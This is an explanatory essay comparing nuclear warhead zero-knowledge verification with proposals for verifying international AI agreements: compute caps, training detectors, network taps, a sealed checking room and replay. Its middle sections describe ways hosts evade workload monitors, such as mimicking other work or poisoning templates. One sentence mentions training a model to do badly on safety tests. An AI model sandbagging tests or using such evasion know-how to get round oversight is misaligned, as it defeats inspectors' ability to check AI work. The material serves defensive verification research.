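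Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, explain how it works. A beam of neutrons passes through the item and hits a set of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons than thin ones, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But the host has already exposed the detectors, in private, to the complement of the picture that the reference item would make. Each detector then ends with

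total = (N − R) + T

N is the number a detector would record with nothing in the way, R is the number that reaches it through the reference item, and T is the number that reaches it through the inspected item. If the two items are identical, T equals R and every detector ends at N.

Take an invented warhead and three detectors, with N set at 1,200. The altered item has a slightly thinner core.

| Detector is behind | Reference lets through | Host's preload | Total for a genuine item | Altered item lets through | Total for the altered item |
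|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,300 |
| The surrounding shell | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,200 |
| The outer edge | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |

These counts are averages. Neutrons arrive at random, so the actual counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For a mean of 1,200, that is about 35, so roughly two thirds of the totals for a genuine item fall between 1,165 and 1,235. The altered item's 1,300 is nearly three standard deviations above the mean. With three detectors, or many more, a genuine item will occasionally produce such a count by chance, so the inspector would want to repeat the test.

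The noise has to be as uninformative as the average. If the host could preload exactly 700 counts behind the core and exactly 300 at the edge, the only randomness would come from the inspected item, and the noise would be about 22 counts behind the core and 30 at the edge. An inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could work out the secret picture from those figures. In the actual protocol, the host also uses neutrons to preload the detectors, so the preload has its own random variation. The two variations combine to give the same noise everywhere. An inspector could have produced equivalent numbers with a random number generator, so the result reveals nothing about the item.

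### Why the host cannot match a fake to its preload

The obvious way for the host to cheat is to prepare a preload that fits the fake. To prevent this, the host has to hand over one set of preloaded detectors for every item, including the reference, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. *Nuclear Science*, in Princeton Alumni Weekly, reports that repeated tests, with inspectors choosing the detectors, would strengthen confidence in the result.

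Suppose there are ten items, one of which is the reference, and the host has slipped in one fake with a matching preload. The fake gets that preload one time in ten. Otherwise it gets an honest preload, and a genuine item gets the wrong one. If the test overlooks such a mismatch at most 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping is at most

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

Philippe and colleagues think 19% may be low enough to deter a host from cheating. Repeating the whole test independently would bring the figure below 4%, and a third round would bring it below 1%. A host who cheats also risks revealing the secret, because a mismatch leaves a visible pattern showing how the fake differs from the real item.

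The inspector can also check the equipment. The inspector chooses which detectors to use from a batch the host has made, and may take the others home to test. Each side measures the beam's strength with its own instruments. After the inspection, the inspector can have some detectors cleared and exposed again to confirm that they work.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel that contain tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, it can turn the droplet into a bubble, which stays in place so someone can count it. Pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets and erases the record. The tubes contain no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could bug.

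The tubes still need guarding. Philippe and colleagues assume that the inspector can only count bubbles and cannot, for example, measure the faint radioactivity that neutrons leave in the tubes. They would also cover the tubes until the exposure is complete, because seeing the preload would reveal the picture.

### The test with metal cubes

At the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes hidden under an aluminium box. Seven tubes stood in a row behind the box. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, and ten exposures added together gave an N of 1,191 bubbles.

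The test used one genuine pattern and four altered ones. The P-value is the chance that a genuine item would produce totals at least as uneven as those observed.

| Item under the box | P-value |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

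The genuine pattern looked like noise, and the first three alterations were unmistakable. The last was borderline: it would have failed if the two sides had agreed to reject any item with a P-value below 0.05, but passed with a limit of 0.01. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such a small change. This weakness is awkward because a cheating state would want to make just this kind of substitution, replacing an expensive material with a cheaper one of the same shape.

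Imperfect detectors threaten secrecy too. The tubes differed in sensitivity by about 4%, which the experimenters measured and corrected for. A simplification they used when preparing the preloads added an error of up to 2%. On a preload of 700 bubbles, that could be an error of 14, too small to detect above the noise of a single test. But averaging over 100 identical warheads would reduce the noise to about 3.5 bubbles, and a constant error of 14 would then be detectable. If the error grew with the preload, it would reveal something about the secret pattern. Philippe and colleagues recognise a related risk from noise in the host's own image of the reference item, and say the host can reduce it by measuring the item more thoroughly.

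The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It supports the basic claim that a blank result can confirm a match. It is still unknown whether the method would catch a well-made fake warhead.

### Scrambling the signal with a secret foil

The researchers at MIT objected that fast neutrons test material poorly. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, the original Princeton method could not by itself tell weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. The article acknowledges later proposals to add other neutron energies. Philippe and colleagues also included several energies in their version of the protocol but tested only one.

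The alternative from Kemp and colleagues uses a beam of high-energy photons. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own set of energies. The beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil whose exact composition only the host knows. Detectors measure the photons that the foil re-emits, and lead shielding blocks radiation coming directly from the warhead. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the fewer photons at the energies uranium-238 absorbs reach the foil, and the fewer the foil's own uranium-238 re-emits.

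The strength of the glow depends on both the warhead and the foil. As a simplified example, a signal of 0.2 could mean that the warhead lets through 50% of the photons and the foil re-emits 40% of those, or that the warhead lets through 25% and the foil re-emits 80%. An inspector who doesn't know the foil can't tell which. But if a reference warhead and a later one both give 0.2 with the same foil, they probably contain the same amount of the isotope. The two sides would need joint custody of the foil to make sure nobody changed it between measurements.

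The MIT team tested the principle with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. For the fake, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same total mass per unit area. The two produced different signals, and the team concluded that the method could distinguish them with high confidence in a realistic time. Inspectors would measure from several random directions to catch a fake that has the right materials in the wrong shape.

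This scheme reveals more than Princeton's because the inspector sees a scrambled spectrum rather than just a blank result. The MIT team accepts that the scheme is not zero-knowledge. Engel and Danagoulian, who built a version that uses neutrons, say that physical encryption aims to protect most useful information but not necessarily all of it.

Engel and Danagoulian argue that equipment which records only scrambled data is much less of a security risk to the host, so they would let the inspector supply it. A host who is confident that nobody can unscramble the data later might even let the inspector take the equipment home after the inspection, which would remove the asymmetry that makes authentication so hard.

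### Neural networks or five hundred loose parts

Some newer proposals involve more computing. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* combines neural networks with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them. Kowitt and colleagues also cite a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the MIT approach with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol using deep learning, but they do not report how well the protocol performed. A neural network might detect fakes that a simple threshold would miss, but the inspector would then have to trust a computer, and possibly a trained model whose outputs are hard to explain.

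Kowitt, Danagoulian and colleagues have removed the computer. They fire short bursts of neutrons through an item and time their arrival. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. A computer that recorded every arrival would hold a detailed and probably secret spectrum.

The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within an agreed period. After each burst, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. One component opens a gate when the voltage reaches a set level, and another closes it at a higher level. Pulses that arrive outside this window go straight to ground. The rest go to a simple counter, which shows the total on a row of lights.

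The circuit has about 500 components, many of them cheap and common, and each is large enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them handle the raw detector signal, the part most likely to contain secrets. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness also scrambles the measurement, so the inspector would see only a few totals that are hard to interpret without knowing the thickness. In a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the totals for plates of highly enriched uranium agreed with one another and differed from those for depleted uranium, which served as the fake.

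An examiner could realistically check all 500 components in the circuit, but Kowitt and colleagues did not work out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron source. They also warn that someone could swap a component during manufacture or shipping.

They leave treaty negotiators to decide where the components should come from and how the two sides should come to trust them. The negotiators would probably return to random selection, since a component that has been cut open can't be used in the circuit.

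## Which properties of AI chips and workloads could get a pass or fail

A circuit of 500 separate components can help check a warhead because it only has to compare a few neutron counts. Governments have not agreed on an equally simple question for AI chips. They might want to check compliance with rules on anything from the number of chips in a building to the use of a model for fraud, and instruments can measure only some of these things.

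*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the task into four goals. For work the host declares, inspectors would confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. Inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared work, both in data centres they know about and in hidden ones. The paper deliberately covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

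A device behind an information barrier cannot help find hidden data centres, because someone has to install it beside chips that the inspectors already know about. It could help with the other three goals if the two sides agreed on suitable attributes.

### Seven candidates

| Attribute | Signal | Threshold | Secret at stake | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type and number | Serial numbers, seals, spot checks | Matches the declaration | Location and capacity of data centres | Measurement |
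| Limits on links between chips | Cabling, data rate on each link | Maximum data rate out of each group of chips | Network layout | Measurement |
| Training or inference | Power, temperature and memory readings | Score from an agreed classifier | Details of the model, if the readings are fine enough | Measurement, with errors |
| Total training compute | Number of chips, speed, utilisation, time | A cap, such as 10²⁵ operations | Size of the model, efficiency of the host's methods | Measurement plus agreed counting rules |
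| Model on an approved list | Hash of the weights, replay of samples | Exact match | Weights, code, users' requests | Measurement, once a list exists |
| Required safety test passed | Score on the test | Agreed maximum or minimum | Weights, test questions | Measurement of the score, judgement about the test |
| No forbidden use | Requests and answers | None that an instrument could apply | Users' data, state secrets | Judgement |

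The attributes near the top are easier to measure and reveal less, but they are less directly related to the harms an agreement would be meant to prevent.

### Counting chips and limiting cables

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. One is the physical inventory listing, which itemises a nuclear facility's material by type, quantity, location and form. Krawec's AI version is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such reports. That obstacle is political, and the measurement itself is about as straightforward as any in arms control, although inspectors would also need to know that a correctly labelled chip is unaltered.

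A chip count limits how much computing a host can do but doesn't show what the chips are doing. Limits on the links between chips could reveal a little more. To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange updates to its weights, while a few chips can answer a user's request and send out only text. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is 200 gigabytes. That would take more than four hours over a link limited to 100 megabits a second, while a million words of text would take less than a second. An agreement could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips and cap the data rate between the groups.

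The cap would have to be low, because engineers can compress updates or exchange them less often. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody had run an extra cable.

Cankaya's design already contains most of the equipment. He would surround groups of a few hundred chips with network taps, which copy the traffic on a link so that the host can store it and the inspector can receive its fingerprint. The taps are meant for recording, but Cankaya notes that an upper limit on covert traffic can itself make undisclosed AI work infeasible. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he puts the upfront cost of tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Links between the chips inside are harder to tap because they carry far more data.

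### A cap on training compute

Of the candidates, total training compute looks most like plutonium mass, because it is a single quantity and a treaty could publish a limit on it without revealing anything about a particular model. For example, from October 2023 until January 2025, American developers had to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

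The calculation is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, which is always below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

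If the cap is 10²⁵, this run exceeds it by 4% and fails. At 38% utilisation, it would pass. The inspector can count the chips and the days, but utilisation depends on the host's software and is hard to see from outside.

Numerical precision causes a bigger problem. AI chips can store numbers in different lengths, and many perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the peak speed of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers, the totals for the same 30 days are as follows:

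| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 × 10²⁵ | 1.56 × 10²⁵ |
| 38% | 0.98 × 10²⁵ | 1.97 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 2.07 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁵ | 2.59 × 10²⁵ |

An inspector who wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers and 38% utilisation would pass a run that was nearly twice the cap. The two sides would also have to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as a whole operation, because no measurement can determine that.

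The inspector could avoid these uncertainties by assuming the worst. At 100% utilisation, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 11.6 days with 16-bit numbers, or 5.8 days with 8-bit numbers. A run shorter than 5.8 days must therefore be under the cap, and the inspector can confirm this without learning anything about the model. But an honest host that trained for 20 days at 40% utilisation, using 16-bit numbers, would fail this test even though its true total was only 0.69 × 10²⁵. The trade-off between false passes and false fails is the same as with plutonium mass, but the uncertainty here is a factor of two or more instead of a few per cent.

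A false utilisation figure can also hide work. If the host declares 30% utilisation when the chips are running at 50%, the undeclared work over 30 days is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes to look for such gaps by having trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work to check it, and having inspectors compare the declared total with an estimate from sensors such as power meters. The IAEA similarly compares declared nuclear material with its own measurements to detect losses. But the proposed method requires working out the best utilisation a given workload could achieve and the power it should draw, which the paper lists as an open research problem. Kimpson reports that the upper limit on hidden computing estimated from power draw becomes much tighter once the inspector can re-run the declared work.

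A cap also applies to a whole model, while meters measure chips, so a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari call this tactic compute structuring. To detect it, someone would have to recognise that the parts belonged to the same run. Limiting the links between groups of chips would help, because an isolated group of 300 of these chips would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation.

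### Telling training from inference

An agreement might ban large training runs but let companies keep serving the models they have. Inspectors would then need to know whether a chip is training a model or serving one.

Training and inference differ physically. In inference, the chip runs data through the model once, in a forward pass. In training, it also runs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, then updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as merely processing it. They argue, correctly, that a host can change when this energy is used but cannot avoid using it. However, an inspector who doesn't know how much text the chips processed can't tell how much energy inference would have needed, so in practice classifiers rely on patterns in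 the readings.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and sampled them once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred simple decision trees. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the non-training samples as training.

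Over five rounds, they then tried to disguise training from the classifier and retrained it to catch the disguises. These included slowing the chip's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked. One trick was to run a copy of it and switch to innocent work whenever the copy began to detect training. Such methods evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of those it had not been trained on.

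Disguises that spread training over several chips were much easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them. This result is more relevant to an agreement on frontier AI, since nobody trains a leading model on one chip. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

The study also depends on readings from software under the host's control. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if special hardware stops the host from forging these readings. For this reason, a project on the funding site Manifund plans to use physical sensors instead.

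In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip is limited to moving data in and out of memory.

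They also tested four disguises, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. The classifier still detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small number of extra weights and so makes the telltale update very short. The detection rate for this disguise fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically for detecting the dip.

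A probe of this kind needs an information barrier because its recordings may be sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover models' structure and weights, and users' text. They sampled the current ten million times a second, but their classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256. An inspector's device could therefore discard most of the data before analysing the rest, much as the plutonium systems use only a narrow window of gamma-ray energies.

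### Comparing with declared work

Kimpson instead tested whether the same type of chip was doing what the host had declared. He recorded 23.4 hours of current and trained a detector only on permitted work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

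An alarm from this detector means only that the work is unlike the recordings, so the inspector would have to find out what had happened. Non-AI test programs, such as one that only multiplied matrices, kept the alarm on almost continuously. The detector also flagged every window of a training run that discarded each weight update and so taught the model nothing.

A host could also sabotage the recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 windows of permitted work, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training raised the threshold so much that the detector completely missed the hardest disguised run. The detector still recognised undisguised training and gave no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Template systems for warheads also fail if the first warhead is a dummy, but a host could spoil this template with only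 90 seconds of training while nobody was watching the chip closely.

Even an honestly made recording may not stay valid as a reference. When Kimpson used about four minutes of text generation from a single day as the reference, the test flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so he recommends recording over several days. All his AI workloads used one model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A company that serves many models would have to record every one.

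Monitoring a whole data centre at its power supply would avoid putting a probe on every chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the maximum power rating, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21% unused. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rhythm of training in readings from an outside meter. They tested the method on simulated power data, but not yet in a working data centre.

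### Approved models, safety tests and forbidden uses

Checking a model against an approved list involves no borderline cases, because the hash of its weights either matches an entry or doesn't. The two sides make the judgement earlier, when they decide which models to approve. A drawback of this strictness is that even the smallest update would need fresh approval. The inspector must also establish that the approved model did the work in question, which requires re-running recorded computations (replay).

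Power readings are a poor substitute. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest approving signatures of chip activity for workloads as specific as one named model running on 128 chips of a given type, but they are unsure whether that signature would differ from the one the same model produces on 16 chips.

A safety test produces a score, so a device could compare it with a limit and show a green or red light. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that someone still has to show that a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a risk test, addresses the danger that worried the governments. A host could also pass by training its model to do badly on the agreed questions. Cankaya expects the tests to change as the technology advances, so the two sides would have to keep renegotiating the attribute.

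Forbidden uses are the hardest to check. Cankaya's examples include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unauthorised users with dangerous work, such as in biology and chemistry. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker might ask a model the same question. To tell them apart, someone or something has to read the conversation and judge its purpose.

Power and temperature readings cannot show whether a model is doing permitted work. Scher and Thiergart expect chip activity to look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. They see this as an advantage, because inspectors could examine the code and inputs while a model worked on harmless data, then check for the same signature when it worked on state secrets. A match might confirm that the same model was still running, but it could not show that the secret work was permitted, because the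 signature doesn't depend on the data.

Cankaya proposes isolated computers on which AI "inspector agents" would screen the conversations. The system could still show a red or green light, but the result would be based on one model's assessment of another model's work. Two governments could run the same inspector program, get the same answer and still disagree about whether it was right.

### A computation leaves nothing to measure

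Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an inspector who skips a container this year, or whose equipment fails, can measure it next year and get practically the same result. But a chip that trained a forbidden model in March shows no sign of it in April. The host can move the model file elsewhere, and inspectors can't tell from the weights alone which chips produced them.

The comparison with warheads fails mainly because inspectors have to collect evidence of a computation while the chips are running, so any evidence they miss during an interruption is lost for good. In the example above, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. If the monitoring failed for a week, the host could do almost a quarter of the capped amount of training unobserved, and it might blame the failure on an accident, such as a loose cable.

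Continuous monitoring also multiplies false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips, each with a detector, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. But a large data centre would clearly need a system far more accurate than these experiments could demonstrate.

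The usual remedy is to make a lasting record of the event as it happens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can later demand the originals. The hashes cover only data sent over the monitored wires, and the host has to keep the originals or be able to reproduce them.

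The contents of a chip's memory are the closest thing to a signature that inspectors could measure directly. Cankaya suggests requesting random pieces of the data a machine is supposed to hold and timing the responses. Local memory responds in roughly 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from another server takes at least ten times as long. Inspectors could also fill the memory with random data to check that there is no space left for a hidden model. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The check also only covers what is in memory at the time.

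### Coarse measures or complete records

Cankaya considers aggregate figures too coarse for his rules, so he would capture enough evidence to identify every individual run of data through a model. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and that a system able to detect this could also detect unapproved models and secret training.

He is right about the rules he lists, because a host could stay under any compute cap and still run a disinformation campaign with an approved model. But he also says that the rules governments negotiate will depend largely on what they can verify. If so, governments might start with a rule they can check with coarse measures, such as a ban on training in certain data centres.

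The argument for coarse measures is that they slow the chip less and reveal less than detailed ones. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings put no measurable load on the chip, while a more detailed monitoring method they cite lengthens the running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. The readings also contain no weights, training data or program code. Companies and governments would probably accept a monitor like this long before they agreed to record every request.

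AMC Insights (2026) proposes starting even further from the chips, with a global network that would monitor electricity grids, semiconductor exports and patterns of cloud use. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. This is meant to solve a problem seen in other treaties, in which no state is willing to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

Coarse measures are therefore best suited to detecting large-scale training, which takes thousands of chips and is hard to disguise. They provide much weaker evidence that a host is using an approved model, and none about what it is using the model for. They also don't remove the need to examine secrets. Scher and Thiergart accept that the host may have to reveal the more sensitive data when a classifier flags a possible violation.

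## A sealed checking room inside a data centre

If an agreement restricts which models a host may run and for what purposes, someone has to examine the secret records. Cankaya would have isolated computers in the host's data centre do this. He calls these computers an "auditing environment", referred to here as a checking room. His working paper is the fullest current description of such a system, but it is a draft that he published so that experts would point out its mistakes.

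### One request, from the customer to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request goes to a group of a few hundred AI chips whose only connection to the outside is a monitored link, and the summary returns over the same link. A network tap copies all traffic on the link, including file transfers and other customers' requests, without distinguishing between them. It divides the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group.

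The inspector receives only the hashes. The host receives an identical copy of them and compares it with hashes of its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else. The host also stores the traffic and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work. The inspector doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the checking room can test it later.

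Some months afterwards, the inspector picks hashes at random, and one of them covers part of the summary. The inspector sends the selection into the checking room over a one-way link. The host then has to supply the original traffic, the matching part of the manifest and everything needed to repeat the computation, including the model's weights. The computers in the room then:

1. hash the supplied traffic and compare the result with the hash from the day of the request;
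2. reassemble the packets into readable files and check them against the manifest;
3. run the declared model again to see whether it produces the same summary;
4. screen the work for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use;
5. compare their verdicts, and release one only if they agree.

The host, the inspector and a third party would each supply some of the computers. If the computers find nothing wrong, the released message could simply repeat the selected hashes. If they find a violation, it could list the hashes of the suspicious records. The contract, the summary and the weights stay in the building.

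A host that cannot produce traffic matching the hash has failed the check. A replay that gives a different summary is less conclusive, because the host may have declared something false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room disagree, they give no verdict. Cankaya would investigate a failed replay or a disagreement, but leaves open what that would involve, since it is partly a political question.

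The system also requires the monitored link to be the chips' only connection to the outside world. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the people who enter the data centre, the cabling of the taps, and suspicious radio or sound emissions from the servers.

### Beside the AVNG

The AVNG, the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium-measuring system, has counterparts for some of these steps but not for others.

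| Task | AVNG | Cankaya's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Detectors measure the item | Taps hash the traffic, and the host stores it |
| Stop anyone changing the evidence later | No counterpart | The inspector holds the hashes |
| Keep the secrets in | Shielded enclosure and cabinet | Isolated, guarded room |
| Control the lines | A one-way data barrier on each line | One-way links into and out of the room |
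| Establish that the record is true | No counterpart, because the item itself is present | Replay |
| Judge the evidence | Fixed comparison with thresholds | Programs that the two sides can replace |
| Report the result | Yes or no | A pass, or the hashes of suspicious records |

The AVNG collects, evaluates and erases its evidence in one session. A computation leaves nothing to measure later, so Cankaya separates capturing the evidence from evaluating it. The taps run all the time and only compute hashes, so they are simple enough to build without software. The evaluation is more complicated and takes place later, on a small sample, in a room that might hold only three racks of servers.

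This separation reverses one of the nuclear designers' rules. The 1999 American requirements banned any archive of secret data, but Cankaya's host has to keep its customers' requests, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the agreement requires. The archive stays with the host, so the inspector gets no data from it. It would still attract hackers, and a company that promises to delete conversations would have to change that promise.

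The programmable checks depart even further from the AVNG, whose software is fixed and minimal. Cankaya wants the checking room to run whatever programs the current rules require. He sees this as an advantage because inspectors could re-examine old records with newer software, and a cheat would have to anticipate what that software might find. But each new program could also leak information. The room's most trusted computers could run only programs that both sides had signed, so both sides would have to review every update.

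### The Secure Gateway Device

In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design for the tap, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. It sits between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. The device hashes the traffic, overwrites parts of each packet that could carry hidden messages, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

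The paper covers only this stage, not the replay, the compliance check, the guarding of the building or the search for undeclared data centres. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving unnoticed, though it cannot stop a host from running one. The reasoning is that most secret work is useless if nobody outside can receive the output.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. They also estimated the cost of storing the traffic. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would send out 200 million tokens a second. Chatbots often send each token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, so a year's output would fill about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).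 At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

That figure covers only the drives, so servers, electricity and backup copies would add to it. But the assumptions about data volume are deliberately pessimistic, and compression and more efficient packaging could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

The two sides also have to agree how much traffic each hash should cover. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and the chips send one answer of 120 packets followed by another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second, so the room has to replay both answers to check it. Covering more packets with each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work for each check.

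Very small groups would also endanger the host's secrets. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Assuming about 1,000 plausible choices for each token, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try every plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens in less than a month, but would need about two billion months for ten tokens. They therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

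### How many records to check

Nobody could replay everything a large data centre does without building a second one. The inspector instead relies on random sampling. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules, a single random check misses the violations with a chance of 1 − p, and n checks all miss them with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

detection chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

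With p at 1% and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An inspector who makes 300 random checks and finds nothing can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the records break the rules. The size of the data centre does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Checks, all clean | Violation rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of catching a violation rate of 0.1% |
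|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

The inspector must choose the sample after receiving the hashes, and the host must be unable to predict the choice. Otherwise the host could keep honest records only for the work it expects the inspector to check.

Sampling is well suited to finding a large secret service, but poorly suited to finding a few dangerous conversations. Cankaya's reference case is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, so even 1% of its traffic is 170 million requests. If a host used an approved model for 100 forbidden requests a day, 10,000 daily checks would have about a 0.006% chance of including one on any given day, and about a 2% chance over a year. Some forbidden uses, such as help with dangerous biology and chemistry,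 might take very few requests.

The formula also assumes that every check detects any violation present. If the screening program detects only half of them, 300 clean checks rule out only a violation rate above 2%, rather than above 1%.

Sampling also makes Cankaya's fallback plan more realistic. He would eventually like to replace the checking room with zero-knowledge proofs, so that no computer under the inspector's control would handle the host's secrets. Such proofs are very slow. He cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028%. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding errors, and most require the host to reveal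 the model's architecture.

### Why an honest replay can give a different answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

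AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. A different order can change the totals slightly, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The rest of the answer may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

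An inspector who ignored this problem would constantly accuse honest hosts. But tolerating differences gives a dishonest host some freedom to hide messages in the answers or run altered software. It could also cause the computers in the checking room to disagree. Researchers have tried measuring how much honest replays differ and accepting only that much difference. They have also tried recording enough detail to make the replay match exactly.

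### Accepting a small difference

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same noise. Token-DiFR, the main test that Karvonen and colleagues propose, is based on this.

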